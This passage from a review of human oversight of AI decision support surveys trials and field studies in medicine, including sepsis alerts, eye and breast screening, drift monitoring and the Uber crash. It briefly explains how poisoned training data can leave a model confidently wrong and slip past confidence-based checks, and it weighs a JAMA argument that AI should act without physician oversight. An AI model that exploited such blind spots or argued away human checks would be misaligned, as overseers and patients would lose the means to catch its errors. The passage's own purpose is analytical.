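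People with the notices did better than people without a model on reviews and birds, but they did better than the model alone only on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues cite this contrast in their review. The notices made no difference to overall accuracy on satellite images, perhaps because people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. People with the notices did not do significantly better overall on any of the three tasks than people who had the model without them, so the evidence for the notices themselves is weaker than the gains on reviews and birds suggest.

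People who had the model but no notices did worse on the woodpeckers than people without the model, because they accepted its wrong answers. The notices removed this loss. On the fake reviews, people who read that the model was probably wrong still couldn't work out the right answer, and their gain came from following the model on the ordinary reviews. A notice therefore helps people correct an error only if they can do the task without the model.

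Someone has to find a model's flaw before a notice can warn people about it. A hospital that knew its pneumonia model underestimated the danger of asthma could show a notice with the prediction for every asthmatic patient, which might be quicker than retraining the model. It would have to recheck the notices after each update, because an update can change where the model errs.

### Whether the person or the model answers first

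Someone who sees the model's answer first may look only for evidence that fits it. One precaution is to have the person answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate. One group saw the model's diagnoses before giving their own, while the other answered first and could then revise. In both groups, the model could also produce a table of agreements and disagreements, with a critique of each diagnosis.

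| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Physician answers first | 82% |
| Model answers first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Chance could explain both the 3-point difference between the two orders and the model's lead over the physicians who used it. Physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that affect a patient most directly. Among physicians who answered first, consulting the model raised the score on these parts in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

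Both groups did much better than the physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues, who gained only 2 points using an ordinary chatbot on the same cases, with the same scoring. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design, which is plausible, but their physicians also had more experience with AI. In their trial, 8% were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 32% in the earlier one.

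Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. This unexpectedly shifted the model's answers towards theirs, although the model was instructed to disregard what the physicians had written. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared on the model's list in 48% of the cases where the physician went first, and in 3% of the others. The second opinion was therefore less independent than it looked. A better design would send the model the case without the physician's answer.

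The model in this trial was usually right, so the results provide little evidence about how well people catch errors. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested the same precaution with a model that became less accurate during the experiment. In it, 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The participants read that the model had been 96% accurate in validation. It was then right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

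Joint accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. Since all the advice in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, participants must have accepted 41.7% of it. Those who had to answer before seeing the advice accepted 47.9% of it, compared with 35.4% for those who saw the advice first. Answering first did not protect participants from wrong advice and may have made them more likely to accept it.

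The participants who answered first kept identifying murmurs about as accurately in their initial answers, but their confidence in those answers fell faster than their trust in the model. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the machine. If so, an accuracy reminder like the one in the ChatGPT trial could do harm once a fault has made the figure outdated. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the model had got worse. This low number is more worrying because the breakdown was far more extreme than most real faults, although a third of the participants were still students.

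Having relevant information beforehand may help people catch a model's errors more than answering before the model does. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, had people decide whether to land a probe on Mars with advice from a simulated computer. Everyone made a decision before seeing the computer's recommendation, but only some first received information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry. These people made better initial and final decisions, and were better at working out when the computer failed. The others never received the information, so the benefit came from having it and not just from when it arrived. In a hospital, a radiologist who has read the patient's notes has a similar advantage over one who sees only the X-ray and a draft report.

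### Payment for independent work

Accepting bad advice can be a rational way to save effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe a person who can either accept the model's answer or work the problem out. Let $P_M$ and $P_H$ be the chances that the model and the person are right, $R$ the reward for a right answer, $L$ the penalty for a wrong one, and $c$ the cost of the effort. Accepting the model's answer pays at least as well when

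$$P_M\ge P_H-\frac{c}{R+L}$$

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and a person would give up 1 penny ($c$) to avoid the effort of working out the answer. Someone who would be right 80% of the time ($P_H$) should then accept any advice with more than a 63% chance of being right. A bonus of $c/P_H$, here 1.25 pence, for each right answer worked out independently would remove this bias towards accepting advice.

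The researchers tested two kinds of bonus with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. A baseline group earned 6 pence for each right answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they chose to solve the image themselves. A third group earned 3 pence, plus 6 more for solving images on which the model's confidence was low.

| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
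|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the model's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right, where people usually beat the model | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Right, where the model usually beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |

People often gamed the flat bonus by pressing the button to solve an image and then entering the model's answer, which earned the bonus without any work. The targeted bonus reduced this behaviour and seemed to direct effort to the right images, but people completed fewer images and reported a heavier mental load.

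The drop in acceptance is too large to be chance, so the experiment is good evidence that pay changes how people use advice. The gain in accuracy is much less certain than Holstein and colleagues report, and is only weak evidence that pay makes people more accurate. They give a very small p-value for an overall difference of 0.09 standard deviations, but with 60 people in each group, an ordinary test could not distinguish a difference that small from zero. Even the 7-point gain where people usually beat the model, about 0.25 standard deviations, would be inconclusive.

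### Handing over cases by confidence

Under a deferral rule, the model hands its doubtful cases to people, so they don't have to spot its errors among hundreds of right answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested such rules on a benchmark of 1,886 items from nine sources. The items covered expert knowledge, fact-checking, reasoning about long texts and detecting deception. More than 420 people recruited online answered them. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence.

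The researchers set aside 300 items that the model found too easy, used part of the remainder to choose confidence thresholds, and tested the rules on 952 items. The model was right on 68.9% of these, and the majority human answer was right on 49.9%. The best combination was right on 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points, or about four items, more than the model alone. The study was far too small to show whether this gain was real.

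Giving items to people could not have helped much, because the model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of items. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 15.5%, so they overlapped considerably. Still, a perfect rule for choosing which items to give people would have raised accuracy to about 78%, and the actual rule achieved less than a twentieth of that improvement. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence didn't show which items people should take. On the deception items, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

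Xu and colleagues then tried to help people with the items on which the model was least confident. In one method, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%, a difference of less than one item on the 122-item test. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on items the model got right and by 5.3 points on items it got wrong, though chance could explain the smaller gain. People also tended to favor the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

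In the other method, the model split each item into smaller questions, and people answered those on which it reported less than 80% confidence. The model then assembled a final answer. This raised scores by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 18 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, but lowered them by 41.7 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. It did not improve scores on deception. When the task was to judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model produced smaller questions about gardening and never passed on the question of whether the AI's behavior was suspicious.

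The participants were not experts, and specialists might more often know the right answer when GPT-5-mini is wrong. With a stronger model, people would probably correct fewer errors, unless the model's confidence also became a better indication of when it was wrong.

### When the model is wrong and confident

Traffic lights, targeted bonuses and confidence-based deferral all need a signal that changes with the model's chance of being wrong. Noisy or unfamiliar inputs sometimes produce such a signal. The sorting robot's confidence dropped when the lights went out, which triggered a request for help.

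Contaminated training data can make a model wrong without lowering its confidence, so its confidence no longer helps people find those errors. Suppose a model states 95% confidence on 1,000 X-rays, and poisoned training records make it wrong on ten of them, while it is right on 95% of the rest. It is then right on about 94% overall, so a calibration check would not reveal the problem. A deferral rule would leave all ten to the model, a targeted bonus would pay nothing for studying them, and a traffic light based on the model's confidence would show the same colour as for the others. Asking several models helps only if they didn't learn from the same bad source.

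Missing knowledge has a similar effect. The pneumonia models had no information that would have lowered their confidence about asthmatic patients, and the model that predicted medical costs could be perfectly calibrated even though cost was the wrong target.

| Remedy | What it needs | How these two faults can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence signals, targeted pay, deferral | Lower confidence on wrong answers | Confidence stays high |
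| Explanations | A person who can see that the reasons are bad | The reasons repeat a plausible falsehood |
| Failure descriptions | Someone who has already found the flaw | An undiscovered flaw has no description |
| Evidence of the person's own | Information that the model lacks | The person's source contains the same error |

The last remedy depends least on the model. A doctor who has examined the patient can have a reason to reject the model's confident answer even if nobody knows that the model is faulty. But the heart-sound experiment showed that people can have the right answer and still give it up.

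### Who should have the last word

If people correct so few errors, perhaps they should step aside wherever models are now more accurate. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* that makes this argument. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors predict that by 2030 AI could be ready to do some, perhaps many, clinical tasks unsupervised. They expect physicians who oversee it to worsen the results, because experts tend to override advice that is better than their own judgement and may lose their skills as they use AI.

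Their evidence includes a test in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. They also cite the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that adding people to a model that was already better than them lowered performance. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated examinations. Two of the four also have a financial interest, since Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

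The formula for the joint error rate supports them when the model is working well. If people accept 60% of wrong answers and the model is 90% accurate, the pair beats the model alone only if they reject fewer than 4.4% of its right answers. At 99% accuracy the limit is 0.4%, so a person who overrules one right answer in 200 does more harm than good. Few people in these experiments came close to rejecting so few right answers.

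The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians take the opposite position, that AI should support physicians and not replace their judgement. One argument for keeping the physician is that a model's average accuracy doesn't apply to every case. The *JAMA* paper itself notes that physicians have matched or beaten models on some cases with atypical features. Another argument is that people and models make different mistakes. In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, people were better at noticing social manipulation, while the model was better at noticing technical threats. People were also slightly more accurate than the model on one of the three deception sets.

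The heart-sound experiment supports both sides. When the model was 90% accurate, the participants lowered accuracy to 81.5%. When it was always wrong, they raised accuracy from zero to 58.3%. If those figures held in practice, keeping the physician would improve average accuracy only if the model was in the always-wrong state for more than about 13% of cases. Faults that bad should be much rarer, which favours the proposal in the *JAMA* article. But an average counts every error equally, and a model that nobody checks could stay broken for a long time. The loss of skill that the article describes also weakens its proposal, because people who no longer practise are less able to take over when the model fails.

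On this evidence, using the model's answer as the final decision is reasonable for familiar cases where someone has tested the model against real outcomes and keeps testing it. The argument for doing so is much weaker where the inputs change or the person has information that the model never receives. People and models make different errors, which is a good reason to keep people involved, but not to let them overrule every answer, since neither people nor confidence scores have reliably identified the cases where the person is right.

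People could instead check the model as a whole. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should watch for malfunctions, because they can see patterns across many patients. A hospital might have radiologists read a random sample of X-rays without seeing the model's answers. If the radiologists err on 20% of yes-or-no questions and the model on 10%, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 13 of every 50. If the model's accuracy drops to 60%, they will disagree on about 22, an increase that is easy to notice even if nobody has identified a specific error. This check would still miss a poisoned model that fails on one X-ray in a thousand.

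## Studies of systems in everyday use

In an experiment, researchers set how often a model errs and make sure that people see its output. Nobody controls either in a working hospital, where staff ignore alerts or work around them, the mix of patients changes from month to month, and the right answer in many cases never becomes known.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first signs are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

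*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. At a threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). By those counts, about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, and in most of these the patient was already getting timely antibiotics. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who were not getting timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

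Epic had reported much better accuracy. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which are too imprecise about what sepsis is and when it begins.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) scored the same model on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, varying only which predictions counted. The model's score depended heavily on when those predictions were made.

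| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test were treated as signs that a doctor suspected sepsis. Once such an order enters the record, it can raise the model's score. If the alert then sounds before the patient meets the formal criteria, an ordinary evaluation counts it as an early detection, although the doctor already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the criteria were met, so an alarm triggered only by the orders would have been credited with predicting 85% of cases without giving anyone new information. Kamran and colleagues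 call this label leakage.

The figure of 0.47 may slightly understate the model's performance. The model has less data early in a stay, and a patient with sepsis can reach a high score only in the hours before the first order, while a patient who never gets such an order has the whole stay to reach one. Even so, an alert seems unlikely to help much if it does no better than chance until a doctor is already worried.

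The event a model is trained to predict may also come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the onset of sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, which many such models are trained to predict. A model could predict this onset perfectly and still alert staff after they would have wanted to start treatment.

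### The revised model and its alerts

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, built with a different method and adjustable to each hospital's records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, which ran silently beside it. Counting only predictions made before clinicians showed suspicion of sepsis lowered the new version's range slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so it does more than repeat what doctors already think.

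The comparison may overstate the new version's performance, because staff saw its alerts but not the old version's. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if someone orders a culture and gives antibiotics, so an alert that prompts both can increase its own chance of being counted as correct. Sepsis rates stayed at their historical level, though, which suggests that this didn't happen often.

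The alert load is still heavy. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients went on to have sepsis, and staff would face 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The 60% also excludes patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the score for them. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there. The threshold that caught 60% was 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory, in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

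The new version's measured performance depends heavily on whether it is evaluated per patient or per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran it silently in three Massachusetts hospitals, without local adjustment. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they checked the scores hour by hour against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The second measure is closer to a nurse's experience, because nurses see alerts one at a time.

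Many hospitals mute the sepsis alarm for some hours after it sounds. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. They think the muting after early false alarms silenced later true ones, because patients who eventually develop sepsis often trigger false alarms first.

A randomised trial at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, tested the original model and, unlike the evidence above, measured whether patients did better. According to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, staff saw the alerts for 285 emergency patients, while the alerts for 313 others were silenced. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the first group and 3.0 hours in the second. Case Western Reserve University reported that patients in the first group also spent more days alive and out of hospital.

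This weak model may have helped because its alerts went to an emergency pharmacist as well as to the doctor, so someone had the job of getting the drug to the patient. Even an alert that gives a doctor no new information can speed up treatment if it prompts a second person to act. The trial can't separate the effect of the score from that of the pharmacist, and it covered one emergency department. But it supports Epic's reply to its critics that hospitals with other workflows had published good results with the same model (reported in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review).

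### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand has few specialists to check for the damage. Nurses in local clinics photograph patients' eyes and send the photographs away to be graded, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google built a model that grades a photograph within minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used it. The fieldwork ran for eight months in two provinces, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

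The model was designed to reject photographs that were too poor to grade. This deferral was sensible and probably prevented wrong answers. But most clinics had no room they could darken, nurses were working quickly, and the model rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Nurses were annoyed when it rejected slightly blurred pictures that they felt able to read themselves. They retook photographs, rescheduled appointments and told patients to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean missing a day's work. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part for that reason. Slow internet connections added to the waiting, as NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* also reports.

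The share of patients affected may have been larger than 21%, because a screening needs images of both eyes. If rejections were independent, 38% of patients would have had at least one rejected image. They surely weren't independent, since both images were taken in the same room by the same nurse, so the true share lies somewhere between 21% and 38%.

The main trouble lay outside the model's grading. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study across Thailand's national programme, found that the model was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease in 7,651 patients, with specialists rereading every image. A laboratory test on clean photographs would have predicted that accuracy, but it could not have predicted that a nurse would advise a patient to skip the test.

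### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial is the best evidence that a model can improve routine care without adding work. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that arrangement or to one in which a model called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. In the second group, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones (a score of 10), and the radiologists could see the model's findings.

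*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists with the model found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.1. The difference just missed statistical significance. The complete results are stronger. The last of them, on cancers that appeared between screenings, came out in *The Lancet* in 2026.

| | With the model | Two radiologists |
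|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the first group also did 44% less reading. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, are the nearest thing to a count of misses. There were 82 with the model and 93 without. Chance could explain that difference, but the trial did show that the model didn't make interval cancers much more common, which was all it was designed to show.

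About two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, and only a third from having fewer interval cancers. Screening found 338 cancers with the model and 262 without. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity with the model would still have been 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. Some of the 76 extra cancers would have turned up at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm, which would make finding them overdiagnosis. Most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets as a sign of real benefit. A real benefit seems likely, but the next round will be a better test, because radiologists should then find fewer cancers in this group if the model only brought diagnoses forward.

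These radiologists did much better than the ones Dratsch and colleagues misled with planted ratings. The model's errors in this trial were not planted and were much rarer, and much of its contribution was selecting where a second person should look. The trial had no group in which the model worked alone, so it doesn't show complementarity in the strict sense.

The results also do not automatically carry over to a new version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a later one on Norwegian records. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed or which grew after screening, the figure stayed at about 45%. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of these would still get only one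 reader.

### Colonoscopy after the software is switched off

A model can also affect what people do without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found an adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

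The drop is probably too large to be chance, but its cause is not known, although press accounts presented it as proof that AI makes doctors lose their skills. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists changes over time, a different mix of patients and the season as other possible explanations. The doctors may also have been busier after the software arrived, since the study's sample contains 795 procedures from before and 1,382 from after, counting those done with and without the software.

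With the software on, the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures. This was below their unaided rate a few months earlier, although detection software usually raises the rate. Either the doctors had become so much worse that the software couldn't make up the difference, or the patients and working conditions had changed for everybody. The second explanation seems at least as plausible after only three months. The study had no comparison group of doctors at similar centres who never got the software, which would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

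The effect may also differ for beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with such software later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. The comparison included only six doctors, so this evidence is also thin. The question matters beyond colonoscopy because a hospital that plans to fall back on its staff when a model fails assumes they can still do the work.

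### Interviews and surveys

Faults that entered a system years earlier are easier to trace by asking the people who built it than by observing its use in a clinic. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and several African countries who worked on applications such as health care, farming and wildlife protection. The researchers use the term "data cascade" for a chain of problems that starts with neglected data and grows as others build on that data. Of the 53 practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one.

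The most common trigger, reported by 54.7%, was that physical conditions were messier in use than in the training data. A team might train a model on images from clean, well-mounted cameras, but in use, wind can shift the cameras or dust can settle on the lenses. These cascades took the longest to appear, sometimes two or three years, and nearly always appeared after the system was in use. Other triggers were too little knowledge of the field (43.4%), rewards that favoured model-building over data work (32.1%) and poor documentation (20.8%). In some projects, health workers had to collect data in addition to their usual duties, without extra pay or an explanation of what the data was for.

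Faults surface late partly because the records held out for testing usually contain the same errors as the training data. The 92% figure is the share of practitioners who have encountered such faults in their careers, not the share of projects that fail.

More recent surveys ask who checks a model's output at work. Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 514 US workers in industries such as manufacturing, construction and warehousing. Among those who could see how their workplace produced its safety documents, 51% said it used AI to help write them. Only 49% of respondents said that anyone independently reviewed those drafts. The answers varied widely by role:

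| Role | Say that someone reviews AI drafts |
|---|---|
| Company leaders | 74% |
| Supervisors and managers | 52% |
| Frontline workers | 36% |
| Safety professionals | 23% |

Frontline workers may not see the reviews, since only 31% of them knew how the documents were produced. That can't easily explain the answers of safety professionals, who would normally do the reviewing. Only 18% of respondents knew of a formal policy on who is accountable for an error, and 36% had seen an AI-written safety document with an outdated rule, a vague instruction or a missing step. A supplier of safety equipment with an interest in the subject ran the poll, and some of the groups must be small, but the gap between leaders and everyone else is still wide enough to take seriously.

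*Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a survey by the research company GWI in which 56% of UK business leaders had made a major decision based on AI output that later proved wrong or misleading. Some leaders now have one model check another, which will catch some errors but not those that both models share.

### Drift monitoring

A model that passed every check on its first day can get worse as conditions change. This is called drift, and monitoring means looking for it while the model is in use. The quickest methods don't require data on outcomes. A hospital can count the model's alerts, or compare this month's inputs with the training data, for example the average age of patients or the share with a missing blood test.

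Counting sepsis alerts would have revealed their rise in spring 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and the total number of alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. But a count can't show whether the alerts were wrong, because the hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

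Measuring a model's accuracy requires outcome data, which can also mislead. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model to predict which of more than five million patients will die or enter hospital within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, found that among the tenth of patients the model ranked highest, the share who died or entered hospital in that period fell from 18.3% to 14.3% over four years, resulting in about 18,000 more false positives.

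Yet the model had barely got worse at ranking patients. In both the first year and the last, the tenth of patients it ranked highest included about 48% of those who died or went into hospital. The share of all patients who died or went into hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. A model that always flags a tenth of patients must produce more false positives when fewer of them have these outcomes. Kolla and colleagues link the drift to the pandemic, but about two-thirds of the fall had already appeared in outcomes measured by March 2020, when the pandemic had hardly begun in the United States. A hospital that watched only the share of correct flags might have replaced a model that still ranked patients almost as well as before.

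Small numbers and delay also make it hard for a clinic to tell whether its model has deteriorated. A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year for breast cancer can expect about 18 interval cancers at the MASAI trial's ordinary rate. If its model deteriorated and the rate rose by 30%, there would be about 23, but chance alone often changes such a count by four or five. The clinic would also have to wait up to two years for a complete count, and by then it might be using a different version of the model.

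Some outcomes are never recorded. If both the model and the doctors miss a case of sepsis and the patient recovers without antibiotics, the record shows no sepsis, and the model's miss counts as a correct negative. A Thai patient who never makes the trip to the specialist has no recorded result either. These gaps tend to occur where the person and the model made the same mistake, so monitoring misses the errors that joint work is least able to catch.

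Finally, a good model can destroy the evidence of its own accuracy. Suppose it flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those would deteriorate without help. Staff treat them and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. The record now shows that 10 of the 100 flagged patients deteriorated, so the model looks right 10% of the time instead of 40%. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction:

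$$\text{share of flags truly right}=P(D\mid A)-\frac{CE}{P(A)}$$

Here $P(D\mid A)$ is the observed share of flagged patients who deteriorate, $P(A)$ is the share of patients flagged, and $CE$ is the change in the overall rate of deterioration caused by using the model. In the example, $CE$ is −0.03, so the formula gives 0.10 + 0.03/0.1, or 40%.

Finding $CE$ is the hard part, because it requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works, and that requires a record of every reason staff had for giving the treatment. So far Ansari and colleagues have tested the method only in simulations. The direct alternative is to hide the model's output for a random sample of patients, which becomes hard to justify once staff believe the model helps.

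Retraining the model on the distorted outcomes would be worse than doing nothing, because the new version would learn that the kind of patient the old one flagged is fairly safe, as the pneumonia models did with asthma. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) point out more generally, in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, that using a model can invalidate its predictions. In radiology, blind rereading of a random sample of images avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on what happened to the patient afterwards, but with sepsis there is no image to reread.

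### Organisation or technical fault

Several of these cases went badly or well for reasons that had little to do with the model's accuracy. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, build a general argument on this. They hold that many failures of joint work come from the way people, tasks and responsibilities fit together, and not from isolated technical faults. From a review of research in five areas, including health care, journalism and defence, they identify six kinds of risk:

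- trust that doesn't match the system's ability
- mental overload
- unclear accountability
- loss of skill
- goals that diverge from people's values
- anxiety and stress about AI

Ahmed and colleagues argue that these problems trigger one another. People with too much output to check start taking shortcuts and accept wrong answers. After years of this, they lose the skill to check and depend on the model more. A remedy for one problem can also worsen another. For example, explanations meant to help people oversee a model can add so much reading that people stop overseeing it. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the strength and direction of these links are largely untested.

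The Thai clinics fit the argument well, because the model graded accurately and the harm came from dark rooms, slow connections and a referral rule that sent patients on long journeys. The MetroHealth trial also fits, since a weak model helped patients once its alerts reached a pharmacist. *From model failure to system harm* adds that a hospital can cut doctors' alerts by having someone else sort them first, which only shifts the work to that person. A study that counted only doctors' alerts would report an improvement.

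The revised sepsis model is the best evidence that model quality matters as well as how the work is organised. The four health systems kept their workflows and changed only the model that triggered the alerts, and accuracy rose at every site. Better organisation could not have produced that gain with the original model, which gave doctors little useful information before they suspected sepsis themselves. MASAI needed both a sensible rule for assigning readers and a model good enough for the rule to work. The Polish study is too ambiguous to be strong evidence about loss of skill.

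Part of the disagreement is about how to classify failures. The original sepsis model's failure was both technical, because its inputs leaked doctors' suspicions, and organisational, because hundreds of hospitals installed it before anyone outside the company had checked it properly. Diverging goals are also listed as an organisational problem, so a model trained to predict cost instead of illness could count as an organisational failure, although the repair was a new target variable.

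These studies do support the claim that the way work is organised strongly affects how much harm a technical fault does. A rejected eye photograph is a minor nuisance if the clinic has an eye specialist next door, but otherwise the patient loses a day's wages. To measure this effect, researchers would have to run the same model under different working arrangements and different models under the same arrangement, and follow patients in each. The sepsis studies come closest, with one trial of a workflow and one comparison of two models, but they took place in different years and measured different things.

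## Accident investigations and case reports

Studies of systems in use can count failures across thousands of cases, but they rarely explain why nobody caught a particular failure. Investigators of a single accident can examine logs, video and messages and question the people involved.

### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's experimental self-driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

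The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal for that label. For example, it assumed that the goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along the lane.

Whenever an object's label changed, the system treated it as new and ignored its earlier positions. The system also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It had to observe their movement to predict that they would cross, and it could do this only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

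| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the lane to the left |
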